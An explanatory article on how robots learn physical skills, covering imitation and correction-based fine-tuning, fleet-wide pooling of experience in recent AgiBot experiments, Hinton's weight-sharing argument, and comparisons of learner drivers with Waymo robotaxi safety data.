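# Robots that learn skills faster than humans: shared learning, skill transfer and the spread of capabilities

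## How robots learn skills

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which machines learn physical tasks from examples and practice. Older methods need an engineer to program the movements in advance. Training produces software that anyone with the file can copy. A person who has learned to plaster a wall can pass on the skill only by teaching it, but the owner of a thousand identical robots can, at least in principle, copy what one has learned to the other 999 and then use the practice of all of them to improve the skill. This is the basis for the idea that robots may come to learn skills faster than people do.

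### Packing a phone

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave five tasks to two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. One was packing a new phone for sale. The robot lifts a phone case off a stack, lays a manual on it, and puts a charging cable into its compartment in the box. The left gripper picks up the charger and passes it in mid-air to the right gripper, which stands it in its slot and tips it over. The robot then puts the case and manual in the box. The right arm braces the box while the left pushes the phone in, sets the lid on at an angle, nudges it straight and presses it down. The task takes two or three minutes.

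An engineer could write this as a motion program: move the gripper to these coordinates, close it, lift, move to those coordinates, open it. Such programs work well when every part arrives in exactly the same place. But a stack of phone cases gets shorter with every box, cables spring back, and lids slip. The programmer has to foresee each of these changes and write a response to it.

A policy replaces the fixed list of movements. It is a learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. The phone packer's policy takes in three camera images, one from the head and one from each wrist, plus 16 numbers that give the positions of the fourteen arm joints and the two grippers. It outputs 30 commands, each also made of 16 numbers, which cover about a second of movement. It then takes in new images and outputs the next set of commands. If the lid has slipped in the meantime,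 the new images show it, and the new commands can adjust for it.

The policy contains a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones, so it needs a source of correct outputs.

### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

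A person can supply the training data through teleoperation, steering the robot from a distance while its cameras and joint sensors record images and joint positions. A recording of the task done correctly is called a demonstration. For each moment in the demonstration, the training software feeds the images and joint positions to the neural network, compares the output with what the person did next, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

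Yu and colleagues started with π0, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence. This kind of model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction (in this case, "Pack the phone") and outputs robot movements. Its developers had already pretrained it, which means training it broadly on large mixed data, so it had some general ability to relate pictures and words to arm movements. The shorter training that followed, on phone-packing demonstrations, is called fine-tuning.

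Fine-tuning a pretrained model still takes work. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how a Siemens team fine-tuned a later version, π0.5, for a single job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to pick a transparent accessory bag out of a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package. The team gathered 2,535 recorded runs, about ten hours in all, over repeated rounds of collecting data, fine-tuning and testing. In some of those rounds, it recorded how to recover from particular failures.

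With demonstrations alone, the phone packer was close to useless. It completed 2 boxes out of 120. Part of the reason is that errors build up over a long task. In the theoretical part of their paper Yu and colleagues treat a task as a chain of independent steps, so that the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of the separate steps:

P(box packed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

A robot that got each of ten steps right two times in three would finish about one box in 58. To finish 98 in 100, it would have to get each step right about 998 times in 1,000. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but in practice one error often makes the next more likely. Demonstrations mostly show what a competent person does when things are going well. Once a small error has left the charger crooked in its slot, the robot is in a situation that the recordings barely cover, and its next movement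 is likely to be worse.

To fix this, the team recorded operators as they watched the robot work, took over when it went wrong, steered it back on course and handed back control. From these recordings, the team used only the stretches under human control as training examples, and discarded the first moments after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. For phone packing, they collected 978 successful runs, with a person in control for 58% of the recorded frames. The success rate rose to 79.2% (95 of 120 boxes).

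The next stage is meant to need less human steering. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, a signal that measures how well an attempt went. The simplest reward for the phone packer is 1 for a closed box with everything in its place and 0 for anything else. This reward carries little information, because one attempt contains around 3,500 recorded time steps and a 0 at the end doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore usually train a second network to estimate how promising each action is, and use those estimates to adjust the policy. Yu and colleagues ran one such method on a single robot, starting from the 79.2% policy and with operators still stepping in to correct it. After about 40 attempts, the policy reached 85%.

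The developers' own method had 96 robots practise at once, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. The robots were then trained to imitate their own successful attempts, with extra emphasis on parts that resembled the moments before a failure. This is closer to imitation than to textbook reinforcement learning, though it also relies on trial and error and on judging each attempt at the end. The robots succeeded with 118 of 120 boxes, and the difference between 2 boxes and 118 is far too large for chance to explain. However, these are the developers' own tests at one site, and with 120 trials the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to above 99%.

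### What remains when the training is over

Once the policy works, the robot no longer needs the recordings, which take up 1.58 gigabytes for a single attempt at phone packing. Copying the skill to another robot requires only the weights, the software that runs the network and a few settings, such as how to crop the camera images and how to scale the 16 numbers. In this experiment, the weights were on cloud servers, which ran the network and sent the movements back to the robots over a fast link, so giving another robot the skill only meant connecting it to the same servers.

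A skill can be copied between identical robots because every number has the same effect on both. If the fifth number in a command drives a certain joint on one robot, it drives the same joint on the other. A person's skill is also stored physically, in the connections between nerve cells, but nobody can copy those connections from one brain to another. The connections are also suited to one person's arm length, strength and eyesight. So an expert explains, demonstrates and corrects, and the pupil has to build the skill again through practice.

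An exact copy of the weights does not guarantee equal performance, however, because robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and hardware. Yu and colleagues therefore tested every policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. The final phone-packing policy succeeded 59 times out of 60 on each. For another task, screwing together a stool, a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded 63.3% of the time on the two test robots, but further training on corrections from only one robot reduced this to 1.7%. The team suggests that the policy had fitted itself too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

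### Where the idea of sharing came from

The idea that robots could share what they learn is older than the methods above. In cloud robotics, as Guizzo describes it in *Google Wants Robots to Acquire New Skills by Learning From Each Other*, robots share data and skills through an online repository. Kuffner's "Cloud-enabled humanoid robots" (2010) is one of the field's early papers.

RoboEarth, a four-year project with European Union funding, tried to build a web-style database of knowledge that any robot could reuse, whatever its hardware (CORDIS, *Connecting robots world-wide*). *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) describes the design and a first implementation, starting from the observation that robots had not yet used the internet to share knowledge as people do. A robot was meant to be able to request an "action recipe", a description of a task that nobody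 had programmed into it. The Technical University of Munich presents a demonstration in which two robots with different hardware, in different places, shared knowledge to serve a drink. The project ended in January 2014 with four robots carrying out a series of tasks in a mocked-up hospital room in Eindhoven (Payne, 2014, *RoboEarth tested in life-like scenario*). One of them, Amigo, used information that other robots had gathered to fetch a carton of milk for an imaginary patient (the Inquirer, 2014, *Europe launches RoboEarth*).

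A recipe of this kind can pass between different kinds of robots because it leaves the detailed movements to each robot's own software. This is also a weakness in phone packing, where the detailed movements are most of the difficulty. The instruction "place lid on box" does little to help a robot stop the lid from toppling over.

Google's experiments of 2016 went after the movements themselves. In a study earlier that year, a group of robot arms had made some 800,000 attempts at grasping objects while a neural network retrained on the results. In October Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan (2016), in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience*, described three further set-ups. Their reasoning was that machines could not explain complex ideas to each other in words, as people do, but could send their experience over a network in an instant. (The first half of that has dated.)

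The first set-up used reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) had robot arms learn to pull a door open with a hook. At every time step, each robot sent a central server its sensor readings, its movement and the reward, which grew as the hook came closer to the handle and as the door opened. The server trained one network on the pooled records, and each robot fetched the latest weights before its next attempt. The part of the network that chose the movements was tiny by today's standards. It turned 21 readings into seven joint commands through two layers of 100 units, with roughly 13,000 weights in total. Early on, the arms moved around in empty space. Once the hook began to catch the handle by accident, the robots learned the skill fairly quickly.

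Two robots needed about 2.5 hours to reach 20 successes in 20 trials, while a single robot needed "significantly more than 4 hours". Using two robots clearly saved elapsed time, but their combined practice came to five robot-hours, which may be no less than the single robot needed.

In the second set-up, robots pushed household objects around in a bin and pooled the recordings to train a predictive model. Given the current camera image and a possible series of movements, the model forecast the images that would follow, though a little blurrily. A user could then click on an object and on the spot where it should go, and the robot would use the forecasts to choose its pushes. Nobody had programmed in anything about objects or physics. Levine and colleagues attributed the result to the breadth of the pooled experience, which a single robot would have needed far longer to gather.

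*Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the third set-up, in which four robots each had their own door and the handles differed. A person first guided each arm by hand through the opening motion, and the robots then practised while the researchers shifted the doors around. The raw recordings stayed on the computer attached to each robot. Only updates to the shared network's weights, which are much smaller than hours of video, went to the central server. The resulting policy opened a door with an unfamiliar handle in most of the positions the team tried, whereas a policy from one robot and one door failed on a new door. When the researchers moved one robot's camera by four or five centimetres, the success rate fell to a little over half.

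These skills were all simple, and an engineer still had to define success in detail. Yahya and colleagues also assumed that their robots were physically similar or identical, which RoboEarth was meant to avoid. Ten years later, the group has grown from four robots to 96, and the task has gone from opening a door to packing in ten steps.

It is still an open question whether any of this amounts to learning faster than a person. The answer depends on what counts as learning time, and on whether copying weights and pooling practice still beat human teaching once demonstrations, corrections and resets are counted. If robots can learn faster, the next questions are how soon a skill that works on one machine reaches the rest of the economy, what happens to the people who do that work now, and who keeps control of the machines when a single update can change how all of them behave.

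## What it means to learn faster than a person

"Faster" can mean in less time or with less practice, which makes it ambiguous even when robots are compared only with each other. In the door-opening experiment by Gu and colleagues, two arms learned in less time than one but may have used at least as much practice in total. Comparing robots with people involves the same ambiguity and a few additional difficulties.

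### Four measures and a standard

"Learning faster" can refer to at least four different quantities:

- the total practice used, added up over all the learners, in robot-hours or person-hours
- the calendar time from the first attempt to competence
- the time it takes to give the next learner the same skill
- the human effort per skill, meaning the hours people spend demonstrating, correcting, labelling attempts and resetting the table

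A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. Yu and colleagues' phone packer needed 978 successful runs with human corrections before the large group of robots could usefully practise on its own. At two to three minutes a run, that is about 33 to 49 hours of recordings, not counting failed attempts and resets. A human packer would probably learn the job within a day or so. The robot's advantage comes afterwards, because the next robot needs only a connection to the same servers to use the skill.

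These quantities can be measured only after someone decides how reliable the learner must be. If the standard is 80% good boxes, the phone packer had almost learned its job after the human corrections, when it reached 79.2%. If the standard is 95%, it learned the job only after 96 robots had practised. If the standard is 99.9%, nobody has shown that it has learned the job.

It also takes a long time to check that a robot meets a high standard. After n attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 boxes takes about 3,000 boxes in a row without a failure. At two and a half minutes per box, that is 125 hours of testing.

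### A worked example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a person needs 40 hours of practice to learn a job. Robots need 2,000 robot-hours to learn the same job (50 robots practising for 40 hours each), plus one hour to install and check the skill on each robot that will use it. For N learners, the total is 40N hours for people and 2,000 + N hours for robots.

| Learners | People (hours) | Robots (hours) |
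|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2,001 |
| 51 | 2,040 | 2,051 |
| 52 | 2,080 | 2,052 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 |

A single robot needs about fifty times as much practice as a single person. With 52 or more learners, the robots need less total practice than the people, and with 1,000 they need less than a tenth as much.

The comparison changes in calendar time, because people can also train side by side. With enough instructors and equipment, 1,000 trainees will all finish after 40 hours of practice, at the same time as the 50 robots. Robots could finish in less than two days instead of a working week by practising through the night, if someone is there to reset the table. The clear difference in time is for later learners, since a recruit who joins a month later needs another 40 hours and a new robot needs one hour.

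In general, if the project costs R robot-hours, a person needs h hours and each installation takes c hours, the robots use less practice once

N > R / (h − c)

The result depends heavily on c. If every new site needs ten hours of adjustment, the break-even point moves from 52 learners to 67. If every site needs 40 hours or more, the project never breaks even, however many robots there are. The stool-assembly result in the previous section matters because a policy that works on the robot that supplied the data but fails on neighbouring robots has a large c. R can also recur. If the manufacturer redesigns the box every year and the robots need retraining from near the beginning, the project has to spend a good part of the 2,000 hours again, while an experienced person may need only a few minutes to adapt.

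An hour of robot practice is not equivalent to an hour of a person's time, though the formula treats them as equal. If one operator has to stand beside each practising robot, the 2,000 robot-hours also take 2,000 hours of human work. If one operator can look after ten robots, they take 200. The trainees' 40 hours also leave out their instructors' time. A claim about cheaper or less laborious learning needs to include the operators' and instructors' hours as well as the robot-hours.

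### How people get better with practice

The invented 40 hours also hides something about people, which is that they don't switch from unskilled to skilled at a particular moment. Psychologists usually describe improvement in speed with the power law of practice. Newell and Rosenbloom, in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), found the pattern across a wide range of tasks. In its simplest form, the time T for the Nth repetition is

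T = B × N^(−a)

where B is the time for the first attempt and a is the learning rate. With a = 0.3, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%. A job that takes ten minutes at first would take about two and a half minutes at the hundredth repetition and about one and a quarter at the thousandth. The first hundred repetitions save seven and a half minutes, and the next nine hundred save a bit more than one.

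Crossman's classic factory study, *A Theory of the Acquisition of Speed-Skill* (1959), found that workers on cigar-making machines were still getting faster after more than a year and over a million cigars. Their improvement flattened out only as they approached the machine's minimum cycle time. A worker might be useful after weeks and still not be at full speed after a year, so someone comparing a robot with that worker can make the robot look quick by using the year or slow by using the weeks.

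Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the power law of practice in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), pointing out that most of the evidence for it came from averages over many people. When they analysed 7,910 individual learning records, they found a better fit with an exponential curve, in which each repetition removes a constant fraction of the improvement still to come. Averaging can create a power law by itself because quick learners finish improving early while slow ones continue, giving the average a long, gradual tail that may describe nobody in the group. If they are right, individuals get close to their own limits sooner than the power law suggests, and comparisons between robots and the long tail of human practice are too favourable to the robots.

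Both curves mainly measure speed, while the robot experiments mostly report success rates. A person's errors may not fall at the same rate as their times.

### Childhood and pretraining

A seventeen-year-old who sits behind a steering wheel for the first time has already spent nearly 90,000 hours, at 14 waking hours a day, practising seeing, judging distance and guessing what other people will do next, some of it from a passenger seat. Sixty hours of driving practice is less than a tenth of one percent of that. A comparison of how fast people and robots learn therefore depends on whether childhood counts towards the human total and whether pretraining counts towards the robot's.

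Whether to count a robot's pretraining and a person's childhood depends on what the comparison is for. A factory owner choosing between hiring and automating can leave both out, because the applicants have already grown up and the model is already trained. Only the additional cost of this job matters, including whatever the model's developer charges. A scientific claim about which learner gets more from an hour of experience should count both. Counting only one makes the comparison unfair. The claim that a robot learned from ten hours of demonstrations leaves out its pretraining, and the claim that a teenager learns to drive in 60 hours leaves out the teenager's childhood.

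Even when a comparison includes both a person's childhood and a robot's pretraining, the two are hard to put on one scale. A childhood prepares a person for thousands of skills, not just driving. Every person also has to go through one, whereas a developer can pretrain a model once and copy the result. One could also count evolution, since a newborn brain already has a good deal of structure, but there is no sensible way to express that in hours of practice. It is most useful to state what the person and the robot each started with.

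### Learner drivers and robotaxis

Driving is one of the few physical skills with good records for both people and machines, so these measures can be tried on it. A robotaxi is a robot, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a fleet of them with no one in the driver's seat.

*Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026), from the British Department for Transport, cites studies that asked people who had passed the driving test how long they had practised. The averages ranged from 37 to 52 hours with an instructor, plus 13 to 20 hours with family or friends, or roughly 50 to 72 hours in all. Individuals probably vary a lot around those averages. The department has since removed its own average from its campaign website, and in *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period* it tells learners that there is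 no minimum number of hours and that the time needed depends on how quickly they learn. Where North American law sets a minimum, it is usually 40 to 50 supervised hours.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, a learner driver covers 1,000 to 1,440 miles in 50 to 72 hours of practice. The fleet has therefore driven as far as about 190,000 to 270,000 learners combined.

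Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a poor measure of how much practice its software needed to become competent, because they were driven after the company judged it fit to drive alone. They leave out the earlier supervised test driving and simulated driving, where most of the learning would have taken place. The figure is a good measure of the software's driving experience, but it doesn't show that the software learns to drive a couple of hundred thousand times more slowly than a teenager.

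A person learns to drive in months, far less time than Waymo needed. Google started the project in 2009, and the public driverless service in Phoenix dates from 2020. An additional car can be ready sooner than an additional person, because it can run the software that the existing cars already use, although opening a new city takes more work. Human effort is hard to compare, because a learner's instruction is easy to count but Waymo's page gives no total for the hours of its engineers, its test drivers or the remote staff whom a car can contact for information in confusing situations.

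Pooling makes the biggest difference to how quickly experience accumulates. In June, Waymo (2026) had put the total to the end of March at more than 220 million miles, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months, or nearly four million a week. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars and cites Waymo's estimate that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime. At that pace, the fleet drives a human lifetime's miles in about a day and a half. A single car, at roughly 1,000 miles a week, would need 16 years.

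### How good is the driver at the end?

Passing a driving test doesn't make someone an average driver. According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on the learner period, crash rates are low while learners drive under supervision, jump to their highest level when they get their licence, and then fall quickly for about six months. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, attribute the improvement partly to growing skill and partly to changes in thrill-seeking and in how the new drivers felt about their status. In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, people licensed at 18 had about 20 crashes a month per 1,000 drivers in the first two months and about 14 a month over the following ten. These are crashes per driver, not per mile, so changes in how much people drove could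 account for some of the drop.

The gap between young and middle-aged drivers is larger still. In Great Britain in 2024, about 127 car drivers aged 17 to 24 died or suffered serious injuries per billion miles, compared with 24 among those aged 56 to 60. These figures reflect both age and experience, and the Department for Transport has no separate figures for novices. More hours of lessons alone may not close the gap. One American study that the department cites pooled the states that had introduced a minimum number of supervised hours and found no significant effect on fatal collisions among 16- and 17-year-olds. A minimum number of months as a learner was associated with a 7% reduction.

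The two headline numbers aren't comparable, because 60 hours of lessons produces a new driver, while robotaxi companies measure their cars against all the drivers in the area, most of whom have been driving for years. It would be more accurate to say that a person reaches that benchmark after 60 hours of lessons and some years on the road.

Against that tougher benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. These numbers cover all crashes, whoever was at fault. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. One of those papers covers the first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary of it reports 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and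 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In those years, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving these cars to the federal regulator, while people often don't report their crashes at all. The researchers therefore read each crash description and counted only the crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

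That is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two figures rest on very different estimates of how often humans crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be riskier. The institute took the whole urban area and made neither adjustment. Both approaches are defensible, and the cars do much better than humans under either (90% fewer injury crashes on Waymo's numbers, 76% on the institute's). But the fivefold difference between the human estimates is a reason not to rely on the exact percentage.

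The small number of crashes is another reason. In the preprint, Waymo does 3% worse than people in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes, when the human rate would have predicted 1.9. Fatal crashes are even rarer. People in the areas the institute studied had one about every 45 million miles, so even over 271 million miles they would have only about six to compare with Waymo's. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about fatalities.

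Critics cited by Infobae argue that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and so mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that injury claims were 92% lower for the robotaxis than for human-driven cars overall, and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models. Newer equipment is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though Waymo helped produce the study.

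The point about distracted drivers is harder to answer. Nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated and compared with Waymo's. Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look a little better, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had no one inside to get hurt.

There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are more reliable than the average local driver on ordinary city streets. It is still unclear whether they are more reliable than a careful driver, and the results don't necessarily apply to motorways, snow or other companies' cars.

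Waymo's published comparison can't show whether the fleet keeps improving as it drives, as new human drivers do in their first months, because it combines results from every version of the software since the start. Teoh and colleagues give yearly rates, which fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But with only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, chance could produce a drop of that size, and the mix of cities also changed between the two years.

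## Pooling experience across a fleet

Waymo's figures can't show how much a fleet gains from sharing its experience, because no second fleet learned the same job without sharing. Robot laboratories can make that comparison directly by training one robot on a task, then training two or four robots on the same task with the same method. Three experiments from 2026 make at least part of this comparison, the largest with 96 robots. The argument that sharing should help is older than these experiments, and its best-known version was mostly about chatbots.

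### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that digital networks can share what they learn in a way that brains can't. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Many computers can run copies of one neural network with exactly the same weights.
2. Each copy can learn from different data, which changes its weights.
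3. The copies can combine their changes, for instance by averaging them, and all adopt the result.
4. Every copy then gains from what all of them have seen, including data it never saw itself.

People can't combine changes in this way, because a connection that practice strengthens in one brain has no exact counterpart in another.

The combining step has a simple form. If N copies start from the same weights w, and training changes them by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the merged weights are

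w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

If each copy takes one small training step on an equal amount of data, the average of those steps is exactly the step a single learner would take on all the data together. Developers of large AI models already train this way, with each chip working on a different slice of the data. Merging the copies is harder when they have trained separately for a long time.

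### Nine minutes or eighty-four years

Hinton also compares how much information each kind of learner can pass on. π0, the model behind the phone packer, has about 3.3 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they come to

3.3 billion × 16 bits ≈ 53 gigabits (6.6 gigabytes)

A connection that carries 100 megabits a second can transfer the 6.6-gigabyte file in just under nine minutes. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries roughly 100 bits, so the file has as many bits as about 530 million sentences. A person who spoke one every five seconds, without sleeping, would need 84 years to say them all.

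That huge gap is in the size of the message, which is a poor guide to how much the receiver learns. A robot with last week's version already has most of the information in the 53 gigabits, and sending the same file again takes another nine minutes and adds nothing. Developers can avoid some of this waste by sending only what has changed. In *SOP* (2026), Pan, Feng and colleagues kept the language part of their model fixed during training and sent the robots about 780 megabytes per update, which would take about a minute on the same connection.

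People can also teach more in a sentence than its length suggests. An experienced packer who tells a new colleague to tilt the lid and catch the far edge first has conveyed about 100 bits, and the colleague's next attempt may already be better. The colleague knows what lids and edges are and how to tilt things, so the packer only has to say which of the things they can already do to use here.

In the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone, and operators marked each one as a success or a failure. Each mark carries at most one bit, so the day's marks gave the robots less than 10,000 bits of information, about as much as a hundred sentences. The camera images and movements carry far more information, but much of it repeats the same table and box.

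This repetition weakens the premise that each copy learns from different data. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, estimating an average from measurements that resemble each other. If n measurements have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 96 robots and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. Training a policy is messier than estimating an average, so this is only an illustration, but 96 robots in one building, with the same lighting and the same batch of boxes, won't supply 96 robots' worth of variety.

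Pooling should help most with rare events. Suppose a charging cable springs out of its compartment in a particular way once in 1,000 attempts. A robot that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If 96 robots make 100 attempts each, the fleet will see it about ten times on average. Pooling adds much less for mistakes that every robot makes in its first hour.

Hinton's chatbots have another advantage over robots, because a computer can feed text to a neural network as fast as its chips allow. A robot takes two or three minutes to pack a phone however fast its processor is, so its owner needs more robots to get more practice in a day. The 96-robot run produced about 660 robot-hours of practice in under seven hours, which would have taken one robot nearly four weeks of non-stop work. Pooling saved a lot of calendar time, but all of the practice still had to happen on real robots.

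### Upload, train, download

In most fleet learning, the robots send in their recordings and a single central copy of the policy learns from all of them, so there are no weights to merge.

*SOP* describes a typical version of this loop. Each robot runs the latest policy, records what happens, including any time a person takes over, and uploads the recording after each attempt. A central computer, the learner, keeps drawing small batches from the pooled recordings and adjusting the policy's weights. It publishes new weights every 25 training steps. Each robot switches to them between attempts, so its policy never changes halfway through a task such as folding a shirt.

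Training also requires choosing which recordings to use. Pan and colleagues gave every task an equal share, so that tasks with more robots couldn't dominate. Within each task, the learner mixed new recordings with old human demonstrations. It used more of whichever kind the policy was currently predicting badly, with extra weight on the new recordings, but each kind made up at least 20% of the mix.

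Sharing recordings and policy updates takes little time compared with the tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a similar system with 16 robots over eight hours. Half of the recordings were available to the learner within 41 seconds, and half of the policy updates reached a robot within 38 seconds of being released. A robot's mistake can therefore start to influence the whole fleet within minutes, though changing the policy noticeably takes many training steps.

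If the fleet merged weights instead, each robot would train its own copy of the model on its own recordings and send in only the changes to its weights. Yahya and colleagues did something close to this with four door-opening arms in 2016. Video from inside a home or factory would never have to leave it, and the fleet could use less bandwidth. A typical phone-packing recording is 1.58 gigabytes, so a hundred take up 158 gigabytes, while a full set of π0's weights takes up 6.6. But every site would need a computer powerful enough to train the model.

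Copies trained apart for too long may also merge badly. Take a toy network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a × b. One copy has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = −1 and b = −1. Both return the input unchanged, but averaging their weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, and the merged network returns zero for every input. Real networks can store the same skill in many more ways. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, found that averaging worked much better when the copies had started from the same weights. Frequent merging also helps, because it gives the copies less time to drift apart.

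A central pool of recordings avoids this problem and lets the learner search one robot's successes for a way to correct another robot's failure. The 96-robot experiment depended on this kind of search.

### One, two and four robots

All three experiments used AgiBot's robots and involved its researchers, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The results of Google's 2016 experiments also favoured sharing, but the skills were far simpler.

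*SOP*, from January 2026, measures speed most directly. The team started with π0.5, which it had already fine-tuned on 160 hours of its own recordings. In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots restocked shop shelves, folded T-shirts and folded cardboard into boxes. They all ran one policy, and operators corrected them when they went wrong. After three hours, the success rates for the three kinds of task were between 94% and 98%.

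To see what difference the number of robots made, the team then repeated the shelf restocking with one, two and four robots and recorded how long each group took to reach 80% success. The speed-ups and robot-hours below are calculated from those times.

| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Speed-up | Robot-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 126.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

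Pan and colleagues describe the speed-up as "approximately linear", and say in their introduction that more robots cut the time "approximately proportionally". The times don't support "proportionally". Each extra robot added a bit less than half of one robot's speed, whereas a proportional cut would have made two robots twice as fast as one and four robots four times as fast. The three points lie on a fairly straight line, so "linear" is defensible, but the line is much shallower than most readers would picture.

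The four robots finished in well under half the time but used about 65% more practice in total, the same tradeoff as in Google's door-opening experiment. Four robots are better than one when speed matters more than the cost of robot-hours.

Even the figure of 2.4 is uncertain, because the single robot only just reached the 80% target, with a success rate of 80.5% at the end of the three hours. If that rate comes from 200 attempts, as in the main experiment, two more failures would have left it below 80%, and there would have been no single-robot time to compare with. The paper's table also has only one time for each group, so it's impossible to tell how much the times would vary if the team repeated the experiment.

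The final success rates are a bit more reliable. After three hours, one robot had reached 80.5%, two robots 88.7% and four robots 92.5%. Again assuming 200 attempts each, the gap between one robot and four is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between two and four could easily be. The team suggests that a single robot's policy fits the quirks of one workstation too closely, which may also have hurt the stool-assembly policy.

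The paper also compares two kinds of experience. Adding 80 more hours of human demonstrations to a model pretrained on only half of the data raised success on the restocking tasks from 57.6% to 61.2%. When the robots instead practised for three hours with corrections, success rose from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours are clock time, so they could be up to 12 robot-hours if all four robots were running, which is still far less than 80. Recordings of the policy's own mistakes seem to improve performance much more per hour than further human demonstrations, which benefits fleets because they produce many mistakes.

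### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

In an experiment that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, sixteen robots shared one policy across eight tasks. Four worked on four kinds of shelf restocking. The other twelve worked in threes on longer jobs that take three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. The fleet practised for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings.

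The method was reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward and a second network that estimated how promising each situation was. Ordinary methods give each situation a single number, which can hide a useful move that works only occasionally. Suppose the pool holds ten recorded moves from the same position, seven with an estimated value of 0.2 and three with a value of 0.9. The average is 0.41, which makes the position look poor even though three of the moves would probably have worked. Wang and colleagues trained the network to predict the whole spread of values and then used a figure from near the top, which would be 0.9 in this example. When the spread was wide, a sign of uncertainty, the method used a more cautious figure. The policy then shifted towards movements with higher estimated values.

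A policy that only imitated human demonstrations averaged 0.76 over the eight tasks. Reinforcement learning on old recordings raised the average to 0.88, and the four hours of shared practice then raised it to 0.95. Almost all of that last gain came from the four long tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The robots were already close to perfect at restocking shelves before the shared practice.

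The long-task scores are averages of marks for each sub-step, not success rates. Trained evaluators gave 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A score of 0.91 is therefore compatible with very different completion rates. If every lost mark came from a failed sub-step, and failures were independent, a robot would complete a seven-step job without a failure only about half the time (0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52). If every lost mark was half a point for a retry, every attempt would have ended with a finished drink or a packed box. The actual completion rate was presumably between these two.

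Sixty robot-hours sounds like very little for eight tasks, but the policy had a large head start. The team began with 652.5 hours of earlier recordings:

- 336.6 hours of human demonstrations
- 128 hours of attempts by older policies
- 187.9 hours in which people deliberately steered the robots into failures and awkward situations

A person was at the controls for at least 524 of those hours. The shared practice was less than a tenth of the earlier total.

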